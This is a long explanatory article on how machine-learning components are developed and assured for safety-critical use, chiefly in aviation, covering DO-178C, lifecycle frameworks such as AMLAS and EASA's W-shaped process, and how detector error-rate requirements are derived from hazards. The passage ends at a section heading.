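# Development processes and formal verification for trustworthy AI: how to build a machine-learning system and show that it can be relied on

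## What assurance requires, and why learned components make it harder

Assurance is justified confidence, open to outside checking, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. Makers of aircraft and railway signals have to provide it before a regulator lets their products into service. For software, they do this largely by recording every step of development, so that an inspector who took no part in the project can trace the system's purpose down to the code and back up through the tests. This is harder with a learned component, whose behaviour a computer adjusts to fit a body of examples, because no engineer writes down the rules it follows. In recent years, aviation regulators, standards bodies and researchers have looked for development processes, mathematical proofs and protective designs that would give inspectors evidence to follow for learned components too.

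### A claim that someone can check

An inspector can't check a claim that a device is safe unless it states what the device must do, under what conditions, and how often it may fail. For example, the claim for a cockpit unit that warns of other aircraft might be that, where every aircraft broadcasts its position, the unit fails to issue the correct avoidance instruction no more than once in 100,000 hours of operation (an illustrative figure). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same elements in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, which defines reliability as the probability that an item performs a required function, under specified conditions, without failure, for a specified period.

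Testing alone could support the claim, but it would take a long time. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, a tester needs about 300,000 hours without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours. That is 34 years for one unit running day and night, and the hours count only if the test conditions match those in service. Aviation's targets for failures that could destroy an aircraft are far stricter. The maker therefore adds evidence about how the unit was developed.

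That evidence has to support four beliefs: that the requirements capture what pilots need, that the assumptions about the airspace are true, that the specification (a precise statement of what the unit must do, and for which inputs) satisfies the requirements if those assumptions hold, and that the finished unit satisfies the specification. Verification is checking that a product meets its specification, and validation is checking that the specification and the product serve the real need. A unit that correctly implements a bad rule passes verification but fails validation.

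Confidence in a system can also lapse. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its lifecycle. Under this framework, a developer sets out those grounds in an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and must keep the argument true as the system and its surroundings change.

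### The V-model and DO-178C

Engineers commonly draw the work that produces this evidence as a letter V. The descriptions become more detailed down the left arm. The team starts from needs and hazards and writes system requirements, for instance that the crew must receive an avoidance instruction early enough to act on it. It then divides the system into parts and divides the requirements among them. The software gets its own high-level requirements, such as a limit on the delay between a new position report and a new instruction. Next, the team writes the detailed design as low-level requirements, which are exact enough for a programmer to write code from them without further decisions. The code sits at the point of the V.

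The team tests in the opposite order up the right arm, each time against the description at the same height on the left. They test single units of code against the detailed design, the assembled software against the high-level requirements, and the complete system against the system requirements. The last step, at the top, is validation, in which the team tries the system in realistic use to check that it meets the need that started the project. Reviewers also validate requirements on the way down, when mistakes are easier to fix.

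DO-178C sets out the detailed expectations for aircraft software. The American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE wrote the standard together, and it has been in use since 2012. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an "acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. A developer who chooses this means must follow it in every applicable respect. DO-178C sets objectives but leaves the order of work open. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists waterfall, agile and model-based development among the ways teams meet those objectives.

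A safety assessment of the whole aircraft system first assigns the software a level from A to E, based on the harm that a failure could cause. The level determines how many objectives apply.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and single conditions |
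| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew barely able to cope | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin or higher workload | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | None |

At the stricter levels, much of this effort goes into traceability, which means recording links from each requirement to the design, the code and the evidence that the requirement is met. An inspector can start from a requirement and find its code and the test that exercises that code, or start from any line of code and find out why it exists. Reviewers check each layer of description against the one above it, and testers derive their tests from the requirements, using inputs both inside and outside the normal range.

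Coverage analysis then uses the code to check the tests. Because the tests come from the requirements, a line that no test reaches signals that a requirement or a test is missing, or that the program contains something nobody asked for. For example, a line might raise an alert if an intruder is both close and converging. One test with both conditions true executes the statement. Decision coverage adds a test in which no alert results. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, in which each condition must be shown to change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: close and converging, close but diverging, and distant but converging. This method works well for programs made of such decisions.

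### A table too large for the aircraft

Collision avoidance also provides the best-studied example of a learned component in aviation. ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS II, the system that now tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The designers of ACAS X modelled encounters between aircraft as a decision problem under uncertainty and used a computer to score every possible instruction, or advisory, in each situation. These scores form a table, whose raw size *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts at hundreds of gigabytes. The table for horizontal manoeuvres still exceeds 2 gigabytes after a roughly 180-fold reduction, whereas a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

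Researchers therefore train a small neural network to reproduce the table. A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a fixed simple function to the next layer. Training automatically adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples called the training data. Developers normally keep other examples, called test data, out of training to measure how the finished network performs on cases it was not trained on.

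The open-source horizontal version that Christensen and colleagues study takes as inputs the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the time until the two aircraft are closest, and the previous advisory. Both aircraft's speeds are fixed at 200 feet per second. The system scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the unit issues the one with the highest score. It uses forty small networks, one for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories, and each network covers a grid of 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 situations. A vertical version takes relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory, and chooses among nine advisories. Each of its nine networks covers about 4 million situations.

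Both versions are reduced stand-ins. Covering the full operating range of the horizontal system at a similar spacing would take about 1.2 billion situations per network. The task is also unusually easy to check because the table gives the right answer at every grid point, whereas no such table exists for a camera that looks for runways. Christensen and colleagues use the whole table for both training and testing, which would be a serious error in most machine learning but makes sense here because the aim is to compress a known function.

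The ranges of those inputs are part of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work and for which its assurance holds. For the horizontal version, it includes distances up to 56,000 feet and times up to 60 seconds. EASA's definition also includes how often values occur within each range and how the permitted range of one quantity depends on another. Conventional software follows its written rules even outside its operating limits, but training shapes a network's behaviour only where there are examples, so the boundary matters more for a network. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats this domain as central to the assurance of learned components and proposes a tabular language for writing it down, since developers have had little guidance on how to do so.

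### Which links break

Each horizontal network that Christensen and colleagues selected has three layers of 100 nodes between input and output, with 21,105 weights and constants in total. An inspector can print them all, but none corresponds to a rule such as "turn left if the intruder approaches from the right", and every advisory depends on thousands of them together. The system still has requirements and a program, but the layer that should connect them is unreadable. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that tracing such values to particular functions is practically impossible, and that a trained model therefore cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives.

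A collision-avoidance network with frozen weights returns the same scores for the same encounter every time. A tester can therefore repeat any test on it, but the inference from tested inputs to untested ones is still statistical. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, makes the same distinction: the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but their logic comes from correlations in the data. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier aviation report that calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic", and argues that identical inputs need not give identical outputs. That is true of text generators that pick each word by a weighted draw, but not of the collision-avoidance network.

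Code coverage fails for a simpler reason, which is that a network's behaviour depends on its weights. The program that runs the network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the fixed function, layer after layer, with almost no branches. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved 100 per cent code coverage. If the weights were replaced with those of a network that always recommends a strong left turn, the advice would be useless, but the code would be identical and the same test would still cover all of it. Code coverage works on conventional programs because their behaviour depends on their branches.

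DO-178C covers numbers that control a program, such as configuration tables, and requires the developer to verify all behaviour that results from them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for large networks, and they are right about networks that take camera images. Even a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels has more possible values than anyone could test. The horizontal collision-avoidance grids, by contrast, together hold about 2.15 million points, which a computer can check one by one. The size of the input space is therefore as much an obstacle as the opacity of the weights, and it is worth looking for cases where a complete check is feasible.

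The training data serve as part of the specification. A requirement to recognise runway signs leaves open what counts as a sign at dusk, half covered by snow or seen at a steep angle, and the labelled images settle this by example. If none of the images show snow, the network has no examples of snow-covered signs to learn from, even though the written requirement is the same. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, holds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it. A reviewer who reads only the written requirements therefore misses part of the specification.

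Finally, learned components are harder to re-test after a change. When a programmer corrects a fault in conventional software, the trace links show which requirements and tests the correction affects, so the team can limit its re-testing. Retraining can change every weight, and each weight affects the answers for many different inputs, so a repair for intruders from behind may alter the advice for intruders ahead. Results vary even when the training procedure stays the same. Christensen and colleagues trained every configuration five times to reduce the influence of chance, and kept the best run for each part of the system. Kapusta and colleagues call for continued monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful configuration control of models that change after deployment. It is prudent to assume that a retrained network is a new component and that the old test results apply only to the previous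 version.

### What survives

Much of the established process does not depend on readable code. Hazard analysis examines what happens if the pilot receives a wrong advisory or none, and the consequences are the same whether the system uses a table or a network. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft aviation standard for machine learning, the standard still requires a functional hazard assessment as a condition of its use. Dmitriev and colleagues find that planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority carry over at every level from D to A. Configuration management must cover the datasets as well as the model. Independent checking also carries over, since it concerns only who does the work.

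DO-178C applies without modification to the ordinary software, such as the operating system and sensor drivers, that surrounds any learned component. The loop that runs the network is also ordinary code, which a team can review and test against the arithmetic it should perform. The team can still test the complete unit from outside against its high-level requirements, which are written in plain text.

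How much this helps a project depends on the assurance level. Dmitriev and colleagues show that a network trained before use and frozen afterwards can meet every applicable objective at level D. The result is sound, but it depends heavily on the fact that level D has no objectives for low-level requirements or code coverage, where networks have the most difficulty. The FAA has already agreed to a route of this kind for a small Collins Aerospace network, described by Bezzecchi and colleagues, that suggests a cruising altitude the pilot is free to ignore. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be acceptable.

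The gaps first appear at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) analysed 23 objectives that apply at that level and met 14 directly. For four more, which concern tests of the executable code, it tested the network model instead. It could justify the remaining five only by designing the surrounding system to contain the network's errors.

There is no agreed method for assuring learned components above level C. The draft standard excludes levels A and B, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as due for publication on 31 December 2026. A wrong advisory from ACAS X could turn an aircraft towards the intruder, and the consequences of that failure fall under the levels that the draft excludes.

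## Choosing a development lifecycle

A development lifecycle divides a project into stages and specifies what a team must have ready before it leaves each one. A team has to choose a lifecycle early, because some evidence is hard to recover later. If nobody recorded where the training images came from, or if the developers have already tuned the model on the test data, the team may have to collect its data again.

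The lifecycles below come from industrial data science (CRISP-ML(Q)), safety research (AMLAS) and aviation (the W-shaped lifecycle). They share most of their activities and differ mainly in how much evidence they require and who will read it.

### CRISP-ML(Q)

Analysts have long organised their projects with CRISP-DM, a six-phase cycle for finding patterns in data. It has no phase for maintaining a model built into a product, which may make decisions for years while conditions change. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds a phase for monitoring and maintenance, and attaches quality checks to the tasks in every phase. The team states what a task must achieve, lists what could go wrong, and chooses a method to reduce any risk that it can't accept.

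The first phase, business and data understanding, starts from a need and the available data. In one example, a factory wants a model to inspect parts because manual inspection fails 3 per cent of the time. The team writes a business criterion (a failure rate below 3 per cent), a matching criterion for the model (accuracy above 97 per cent) and an economic criterion, such as the saving per part. It also checks the quality of the data. The phase ends with a review of these documents, and the team should stop or pause the project if it has too few examples. The accuracy criterion needs care because a model that passes every part will meet it if fewer than 3 per cent of parts are faulty.

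In data preparation, the team selects, cleans and standardises the raw data, then puts the resulting dataset under version control. The team reopens the dataset if later work reveals errors in it. In modelling, the team trains one or more models on the dataset and records the algorithm, data, settings and software versions so that another team could repeat the training. Because training involves chance, the team should run it several times from different random starting points and report the average and spread of the results. Studer and colleagues describe reporting only the best run as a "common but dubious practice".

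Evaluation uses test data, ideally collected by a separate team. Experts in the subject and in machine learning compare the results with the criteria from the first phase and decide whether to deploy the model. Deployment proceeds in steps, under conditions progressively closer to real use, with an older version or a rule-based system ready as a fallback. In the last phase, the team compares incoming data with the training data, because the two can diverge when the world changes, a sensor ages or a software update alters a unit of measurement. The team then updates the model and evaluates it again.

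CRISP-ML(Q) suits a model whose mistakes cost money. Studer and colleagues state that they did not design it for safety-critical systems. Its criteria come from business goals, and no phase requires the team to work out how an error could hurt someone.

### AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, starts from those hazards. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes six stages that run alongside development. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions behind it. Together, the completed templates form the component's safety case, an assurance case whose claim is about safety.

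| Stage | Input | Activity | Output | Check before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Decide which safety requirements fall to the component | Safety requirements for the component | The requirements trace to the system's hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component | Translate them into measurable performance and robustness | Safety requirements for the model | Expert review or simulation |
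| 3. Data | Safety requirements for the model | Specify, collect and prepare data | Three separate datasets and a log of their origin | The data meet their specification |
| 4. Learning | Model requirements; development and internal test data | Train the model | Trained model | Internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Trained model; verification data | Check the model against each requirement | Verification results | The model meets every requirement |
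| 6. Deployment | Verified model; the wider system | Integrate the model | Integrated component | Tests of the component within the system |

The team keeps the verification data out of the development stages, so that the fifth stage tests the model on cases that did not influence its design.

A finding at any stage can take the team back to an earlier one. If a pedestrian detector fails verification at dusk, for example, the team might collect more images taken at dusk, train the model differently or reconsider the requirement. Relaxing the requirement needs the most scrutiny, because it removes the failure from the record without changing the model. Doing so would be legitimate if the maker also stopped the vehicle from driving itself at dusk.

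The full process produces substantial paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for emergency braking, counts 34 artefacts, including the inputs and blank templates.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the team must get the system's safety requirements, including the acceptable level of risk, from outside AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues focus on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before it enters service. They expect the stages on requirements and data to help with other kinds of learning. None of the six stages covers the period after the model enters service, so the team also needs a process for monitoring and retraining.

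### The W-shaped lifecycle

EASA's lifecycle for learned components joins two Vs into a W. In the first V, a team designs, trains and verifies the model. In the second, the team implements the model on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again. The conventional parts of the system go through an ordinary V at the same time. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers train models on powerful computers with tools that may not suit an aircraft, and that moving to a smaller computer can subtly change the results. Verifying twice lets engineers tell whether a wrong advisory comes from the trained model or its implementation.

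For a collision-avoidance network, the work would run roughly as follows:

1. The team plans the whole process, then derives requirements for the component and its data from the system's requirements and operating conditions. Specialists review them. Some decisions trace to no higher requirement, such as fixing both aircraft's speeds, and the team must pass these to whoever assesses the safety of the whole system.
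2. The team collects and labels data and divides them into training data, validation data (for choosing between candidate models) and test data. It checks that they are accurate, complete, representative and traceable to their source. In safety-related uses, the test data may not share a single data point with the other two sets. EASA normally prefers real test data, but makes an exception for a network that imitates a more detailed model, as this one does, so all its test data could come from the table.
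3. Before training, the team records the type of network, the training algorithm, the measures of performance and stability, and the levels it will accept. It then trains the model.
4. The team runs the trained model on the test data and compares the results with those levels. It also estimates how much worse the model might do on new inputs. If the results fall short, it returns to the data, the training or the requirements.
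5. The second V begins with an exact description of the trained model, which, as Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, explain, leaves out training matters such as the learning rate. Engineers build the aircraft version from this description under DO-178C.
6. The engineers run the test data on the implemented model and test the component against its requirements. It then rejoins the ordinary V for testing with the rest of the system.

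The draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, takes the same approach. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* presents the standard's core lifecycle and compares it with EASA's guidance, AMLAS and others. The standard fits between the existing standard for whole aircraft systems and DO-178C for software, and leaves both unchanged. As in DO-178C, the objectives and required evidence depend on the assurance level.

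The W-shaped lifecycle ends, but operators keep learning about a model's weaknesses for as long as they use it. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the W with ideas from DevOps, in which developers and operators work together to release frequent updates. Data from service would prompt a re-evaluation of the component and, if necessary, another pass through the W. The high-level requirements would stay fixed so separately built subsystems still fit together, while the detailed requirements for each subsystem could change. The proposal addresses a real gap, but hardware can't change as often as software, and each update needs new evidence.

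EASA's current position is stricter. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says that models must learn offline and that updated models must enter service through a controlled, documented change. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that even a change of hardware platform requires an analysis of which objectives the applicant must meet again.

### Matching the lifecycle to the project

| Lifecycle | Main users | Evidence it leaves | Iteration and retraining | Outside its scope |
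|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP-ML(Q) | Industrial data-science teams | Success criteria, data quality report, training records, test results | The team can return to earlier phases; monitoring triggers updates | Safety-critical systems |
| AMLAS | Safety engineers and developers of autonomous systems | A safety argument for each stage, with supporting records | Findings reopen earlier stages; no stage for operation | System-level safety analysis; little on learning other than offline supervised |
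| EASA's W (2024 guidance) | Applicants for European aviation approval | Plans, requirements, data records, verification results from both Vs | Loops during development; offline retraining as a controlled change | Learning in service; reinforcement learning; levels A and B |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Makers of aircraft and air traffic equipment, after publication | Evidence against objectives that vary with the assurance level | As in EASA's W | Learning in service; unsupervised and reinforcement learning; levels A and B; information security; human factors |

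The aviation documents in the table do not cover reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Unsupervised learning finds structure in unlabelled data. EASA's 2024 guidance includes some provisions for unsupervised learning, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency will at first accept only supervised models trained offline.

An aviation applicant has little reason to depart from the W-shaped process, since the regulators helped develop it. Other teams can combine methods. AMLAS does not prescribe a development process, so a team building a warehouse robot could organise its daily work with CRISP-ML(Q) and use AMLAS to build the safety argument. The team would need to start AMLAS scoping first, because the hazards determine which data to collect.

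Other frameworks are more general. ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard from 2023, adapts the established life-cycle processes of systems and software engineering to AI. ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. Auditors can certify an organisation against it, but the certificate does not show that any particular model performs well. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has published a life cycle for trustworthy AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has published a repeatable assurance process in which a team discovers, assesses and manages a system's risks throughout its life. The team records the planned work in an assurance plan.

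### The rules in December 2026

The publication date of ED-324/ARP6983 has slipped repeatedly, so planning a project around the current date is risky. An older EUROCAE page listed a target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The draft is now due at the end of December 2026, and EUROCAE lists the working group's next meeting for 7 December. Companion reports with supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027.

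Until the standard appears, applicants agree with the regulator on the evidence for each project. In the United States they do this through the FAA's issue papers, as Collins Aerospace did for its cruising-altitude network. In Europe, EASA sets special conditions based on its guidance.

EASA is also writing binding rules, in two steps. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will connect these specifications to the regulations for each part of aviation. EASA's account of its recent work, prepared for a September 2026 conference, includes the first proposal but not the second. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that ED-324 may arrive too late to support these rules.

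EASA (2026) put a proposed third issue of its guidance out for comment from June to August. The proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts) and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

The pressure for these rules comes from the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and safety functions in many regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must:

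- manage risks throughout the system's life
- control the quality of the training, validation and test data
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic event logs
- give users adequate instructions and make human oversight possible
- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- run a quality management system, have the system's conformity assessed before sale, and monitor it afterwards

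These duties do not prescribe a lifecycle, but a team that follows one will produce much of the required documentation as it works. They were originally set to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Act's requirements apply to aircraft by a separate route, through aviation law, which is why EASA based its proposal on them. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating text on the omnibus from March, would amend both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation.

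### Does a good process show that the product is safe?

All these lifecycles assume, with good reason, that careful development gives grounds for trusting the result. A study of eye-disease diagnosis cited by Hawkins and colleagues suggests that careful procedures prevent errors. In that study, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled each image's label by discussion instead of by majority vote.

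Procedures also expose errors that an overall score can hide. Hawkins and colleagues describe a DeepMind model for detacting acute kidney failure whose reported accuracy was impressive, although 93.6 per cent of the patients in its training data were male. If the test patients were mostly male too, the overall score would be a poor measure of the model's accuracy for women. A written requirement for balance between the sexes would have revealed the problem before training began.

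Finally, process records make test results believable. A score of 99 per cent means little if the developers tuned the model on the test data, and an inspector can't tell from the score whether they did. Even a test set that wasn't used for tuning can mislead if it shares a flaw with the training data. Studer and colleagues cite an image classifier that did very well in testing but recognised horses partly by a copyright tag on the pictures, a clue that would be missing from photographs without the tag.

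Nobody has measured well how much a more rigorous process lowers the failure rate. Aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours, a hundred times stricter than for a hazardous one. DO-178C handles the more severe category by moving from level B to level A, which adds 2 objectives, 12 independent checks and a stricter form of code coverage. These steps are sensible, but there is no good evidence that they make software a hundred times more reliable. Aviation's safety record fits the view that the process works, but it also reflects backup systems, trained crews and cautious design. Learned components have hardly any service record.

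The FAA has a related worry about ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its concern that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed product. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for several measurable characteristics of the finished model and to show that the deployed system meets them:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
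- its expected error on new inputs, and the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much its output changes when an input changes slightly
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

For the collision-avoidance network, this would mean reporting how often its advisory agrees with the table and how often a small change in the intruder's distance reverses the recommended turn.

The disagreement is partly about emphasis. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their draft as performance-based, and the W-shaped lifecycle includes two rounds of verification. But a developer could meet every objective for planning and records and still have a mediocre model, so the FAA is right to want the finished product's results stated separately.

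The best reply to the objection is to use each kind of evidence to support a different claim, as Hawkins and colleagues do in their argument templates. Verification results support the claim that the model meets its safety requirements, while evidence about the process supports confidence in the model's data and training. Good records then can't make up for a failed test, but they are still needed to show that a good test result came from a fair test. Process evidence can't imply a particular failure rate, and this approach doesn't require it to. An assessor can ask which error each procedure would prevent or reveal, and give little weight to any procedure that would do neither.

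### Objectives that are hard or impossible to verify

This approach works only if the objectives can be checked. In their work on extending the W, Christensen and colleagues report a criticism that some of EASA's objectives can be verified only empirically and others cannot be verified at all.

EASA's requirement for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" illustrates the difficulty. A generalisation bound is a limit on the gap between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate on new inputs from the same source. One classic bound that EASA quotes is:

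gap < √((d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns of answers a type of model can fit. Consider a network that gives yes-or-no answers and has 21,105 weights and constants, the same number as each of the horizontal collision-avoidance networks. Suppose that d equals this number, although it is usually higher for such networks, and that training used 53,792 randomly drawn examples. With δ at 5 per cent, the bound is 0.80, so a network that made no errors in training might still be wrong on up to 80 per cent of new inputs. Reducing the bound to 1 per cent would take about 2.6 billion examples.

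EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. It points to bounds from the testing phase as an alternative, because they do not depend on the model's complexity. About 15,000 independent test examples are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured one. Such a bound meets the objective empirically, but it holds only if the test examples represent the conditions in service.

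EASA requires applicants to verify that their data are complete and representative. One method it suggests is to divide the range of each operating parameter into intervals and count the examples in every combination. This works for the collision-avoidance network, which has a few numerical inputs. But EASA concedes that it is impossible to codify every possible background in camera images. MLEAP, a research project that EASA initiated, found that judging completeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena that a system will meet. Nobody has that knowledge for a system that detects runways in camera images. The applicant can show that the images cover every listed combination of weather, light and viewing angle, but can't prove that the list includes everything that matters.

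## Writing requirements for the model and its data

A team must decide what the model has to do, and under what conditions, before it can judge whether its data are complete. In a safety-related project, the team starts from a hazard and must justify in writing each step from that hazard to the data.

### From a hazard to a requirement on the detector

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a self-driving car approaching a crossing. The hazard is that the car fails to stop for someone who is crossing, so the requirement on the vehicle is that it must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.

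The team then divides the requirement among the parts of the car, including the camera, the object detector, the software that decides when to brake, and the brakes. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues allow the detector a smaller share if a conventional component or a human supervisor provides backup, but the team must account for people's tendency to trust automation too much. Gauerhof and colleagues require the detector to report the correct position of every pedestrian on or within one metre of the crossing when the car is 50 metres away.

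The distance is based on the car's speed and braking. The car travels at up to 60 kilometres per hour and can comfortably slow by about 20 kilometres per hour each second on a damp road. Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that it needs around 50 metres to stop. Steady braking at that rate would stop it in 25 metres, so their figure includes an unexplained margin of about 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds of travel at full speed. A margin is sensible because the car needs time to react before braking, but the team should record it. Otherwise, a later engineer might rely on the same 25 metres for some other purpose.

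The detector's share then becomes four requirements that say how well it must perform and when:

| Type | Requirement on the detector | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 in 5 frames | The camera supplies 30 frames per second, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
| Performance | Place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position | Engineers judged this a sufficient safety margin |
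| Robustness | Perform as required throughout the operational design domain | Outside it, the car switches to a safe mode or manual driving |
| Robustness | Perform as required despite defined component failures | Parts wear out; lenses get scratched |

The limit on missed frames should be tighter. A detector that misses 20 per cent of the frames in one second could miss six in a row, while the car travels more than three metres. The stated reason for the limit holds only for isolated misses, so the limit should apply to any five consecutive frames.

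Gauerhof and colleagues' requirements don't cover unnecessary stops, which can cause rear-end collisions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* requires its pedestrian detector to reject inputs that don't resemble its training data, so that the car doesn't brake for people who aren't there. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets three limits for a stop-sign detector. It must find a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in less than 1 per cent of frames. At 30 frames per second, 1 per cent would mean a false sign about every three seconds, so this limit is safe only if the next component ignores isolated detections.

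Paterson and colleagues then replace the three limits with a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. They recognise that the developer must show that meeting this minimum guarantees all three original limits. That is hard because fewer false alarms can offset extra misses in a combined score. It is safer to keep the separate limits and test each one.

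### Turning a failure target into an error rate

Engineers can use their judgement to set a figure such as 1 in 5 frames, but it is better to derive it from the rate of dangerous failures the system is allowed to have. Paterson and colleagues outline how to do this for stop signs. The team decides how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver. It divides this by the number of signs the car will meet, then works out how many frames of each sign the detector has to get right.

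Engineers judge hardware by its measured random failures but rely on rigorous development for software, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains. A trained network, however, has an error rate that a team can measure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses this fact to connect the safety target for an aircraft system to the permitted error rate of its network.

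The system watches for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the pilots if they approach one. Because the pilots also look out for signs, a malfunction of the warning counts as minor and may happen no more than once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which shows how failures of the parts combine into a failure of the whole, sets the limit for missed signs at 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this limit because an aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight. The system may therefore miss a sign in no more than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

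The detector gets several chances at each sign. It must find the sign from up to 85 metres away, at a taxiing speed of up to 30 knots. The pilot's reaction and the braking use up about 66 of those metres, which leaves little more than a second for detection. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, then:

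P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images the network gets wrong. The result equals the budget when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The network is therefore allowed to miss the sign in one image out of ten, although the system is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000.

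The answer depends on the method of calculation. Pai reports that an earlier analysis of the same system used a Poisson approximation and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 when 5 images were enough for confirmation. Under the exact formula, that combination has a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Successive images show the same sign in the same light, so a network that misses the sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. Suppose that snow covers one sign in 1,000 and the network misses each snow-covered sign in all 12 images. The average miss rate per image rises only from 10 to 10.1 per cent, but the snow-covered signs alone cause failures at five times the permitted rate.

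Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but considers it acceptable to assume independence when setting requirements, as long as the team doesn't rely on that assumption when checking them. This is reasonable only if the team keeps the original requirement on whole encounters, as Pai does, and tests the network against it on real sequences of images, because a network can meet the limit for single images and still break the limit for whole encounters, which is the one that matters for safety. Pai also leaves false alarms for later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the present requirements too optimistic.

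### Writing down the operating conditions

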